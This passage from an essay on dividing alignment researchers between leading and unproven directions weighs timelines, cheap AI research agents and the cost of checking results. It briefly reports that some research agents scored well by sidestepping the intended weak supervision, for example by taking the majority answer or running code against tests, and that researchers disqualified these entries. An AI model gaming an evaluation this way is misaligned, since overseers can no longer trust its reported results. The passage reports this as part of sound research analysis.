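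People who favor concentrating effort on the leading plan implicitly claim that little time is left, that the plan is far from exhausted, or that unproven directions are very unlikely to succeed. Each claim needs different evidence. Faster AI progress supports the first but has little bearing on the other two. A long record of useful experiments on current AI models supports the second only if the results carry over to later models.

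They may also have a different standard of success in mind. *PSA*, a post by two people who work on AI safety, argues that very little safety work directly tries to align superintelligent systems, though much of it has that as an indirect aim. The post takes no position on whether this is bad. Suppose the leading plan has a 50% chance of making near-term systems safe but only a 5% chance of working on superintelligent ones, and an unproven direction also has a 5% chance of working on superintelligent ones. If success means aligning superintelligent systems, the two are equally promising and each should get half the researchers. Two people could therefore agree on every technical fact and still want very different divisions because they are trying to solve different problems.

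Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that research can be valuable even if it is unfinished when powerful AI arrives. AIs could continue the work, and people can direct them better if they already understand the problem. Without such research programs, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study. Nesov thinks this applies especially to decision theory and the theory of agents, which might take humans decades to make useful without AI.

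In a reply to Nesov, Charbel-Raphaël estimates that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful. Time spent on it is also time not spent on present systems or policy, and a mistaken theory could mislead future AI researchers. Long-term work can still be justified after this discount. With Nk at 4.28, a direction half as likely to work as the leading plan drops to a twentieth, and its share falls from 42% to 15%. One that starts at a tenth drops to a hundredth and gets nobody.

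Whether AI researchers would continue an unpopular program depends on who controls them. Nikola Jurkovic replied to Nesov that AI researchers are unlikely to pursue a direction that the leaders of AI companies do not respect, so human researchers should make their case credible to those leaders now. John Wentworth disagreed, expecting that at least one company would sell access to nearly the best models, which outsiders could use for their own research. Lucas Teixeira objected that the companies would still have far more computing power than outsiders. If Jurkovic and Teixeira are right, the directions least popular with companies would benefit least from being handed over to AI researchers, and these may include some of the most neglected ones.

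### Cheap AI research labor

AI agents are already cheap enough to change how the models divide researchers between directions. The nine agents that Wen and colleagues ran did 800 hours of research in five days for about $18,000, or $22 an hour. If such labor increased Nk tenfold, from 0.6 to 6, a direction half as likely to work as the leading plan would get 44% of researchers instead of none. A direction a tenth as likely to work would get 31% instead of none. Extra labor favors exploration because each added researcher contributes less to the leading plan than the one before.

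Some evidence suggests that attempts that take few resources can find things human judgment would miss. Wen and colleagues' agents succeeded in several directions that their designers had expected to fail. Agents that planned their own work ran small tests before larger experiments, and they did better than agents following a fixed workflow. Anthropic suggests that generating many ideas could compensate for weak judgment about which ones are promising. However, agents tend to converge on similar ideas, which limits this.

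The larger obstacle is checking the results. Some agents found ways to score well without using the weak model's supervision as intended. On mathematics tasks, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. On a coding task that required the model to judge whether code was correct, an agent ran the code against tests and used the results. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. Some legitimate results also failed to carry over to other tasks. The best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics tasks and 0.47 on coding, while the second best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made performance on coding worse.

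Exploring less promising ideas makes this problem harder even if nobody cheats. Suppose a test passes 90% of sound ideas and 5% of unsound ones. If 100 of 1,000 ideas are sound, 90 sound ideas and 45 unsound ones pass, so an idea that passes has a 67% chance of being sound. If only 10 are sound, 9 sound ideas and about 50 unsound ones pass, and the chance falls to 15%. Reducing the test's error rate on unsound ideas from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 65%. A community with abundant AI labor could therefore gain more from a better test than from another thousand ideas.

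Anthropic expects the bottleneck in alignment research to move from producing ideas to evaluating them, as do Wen and colleagues. If people's time for checking is the scarce resource, N in the share formula should count hours of checking, and adding agents does not raise it. Unproven work may also take longer to check because there are fewer established tests for it. With Nk at 4.28 and equal checking times, an unproven direction gets no checking time once the leading plan is more than 72 times as likely to work. If the unproven direction takes three times as long to check, that threshold falls to 24, and the share of time for a direction a tenth as likely to work as the leading plan falls from 23% to 15%.

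Wen and colleagues hope that handing clearly defined problems to agents will free people to work on vaguer and riskier ones. People would then shift toward exploration as agents took over more of the exploitation. But if a person needs six minutes to check each hour of an agent's work, a thousand agents working eight hours a day would need 100 full-time checkers. People would have more time for risky ideas only if they limited the number of agents or found a reliable way to automate much of the checking.

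In a later report, Anthropic says that measuring the success of alignment research is enormously challenging, although benchmarks and automated audits can now quantify common failures such as deception and sycophancy. Cheap AI labor makes it easier to explore many remedies for these failures, but it helps much less with work that lacks such measures. Unless people set aside time for that work, AI labor could lead the field to try more approaches while drawing more of its effort toward problems it can already measure.
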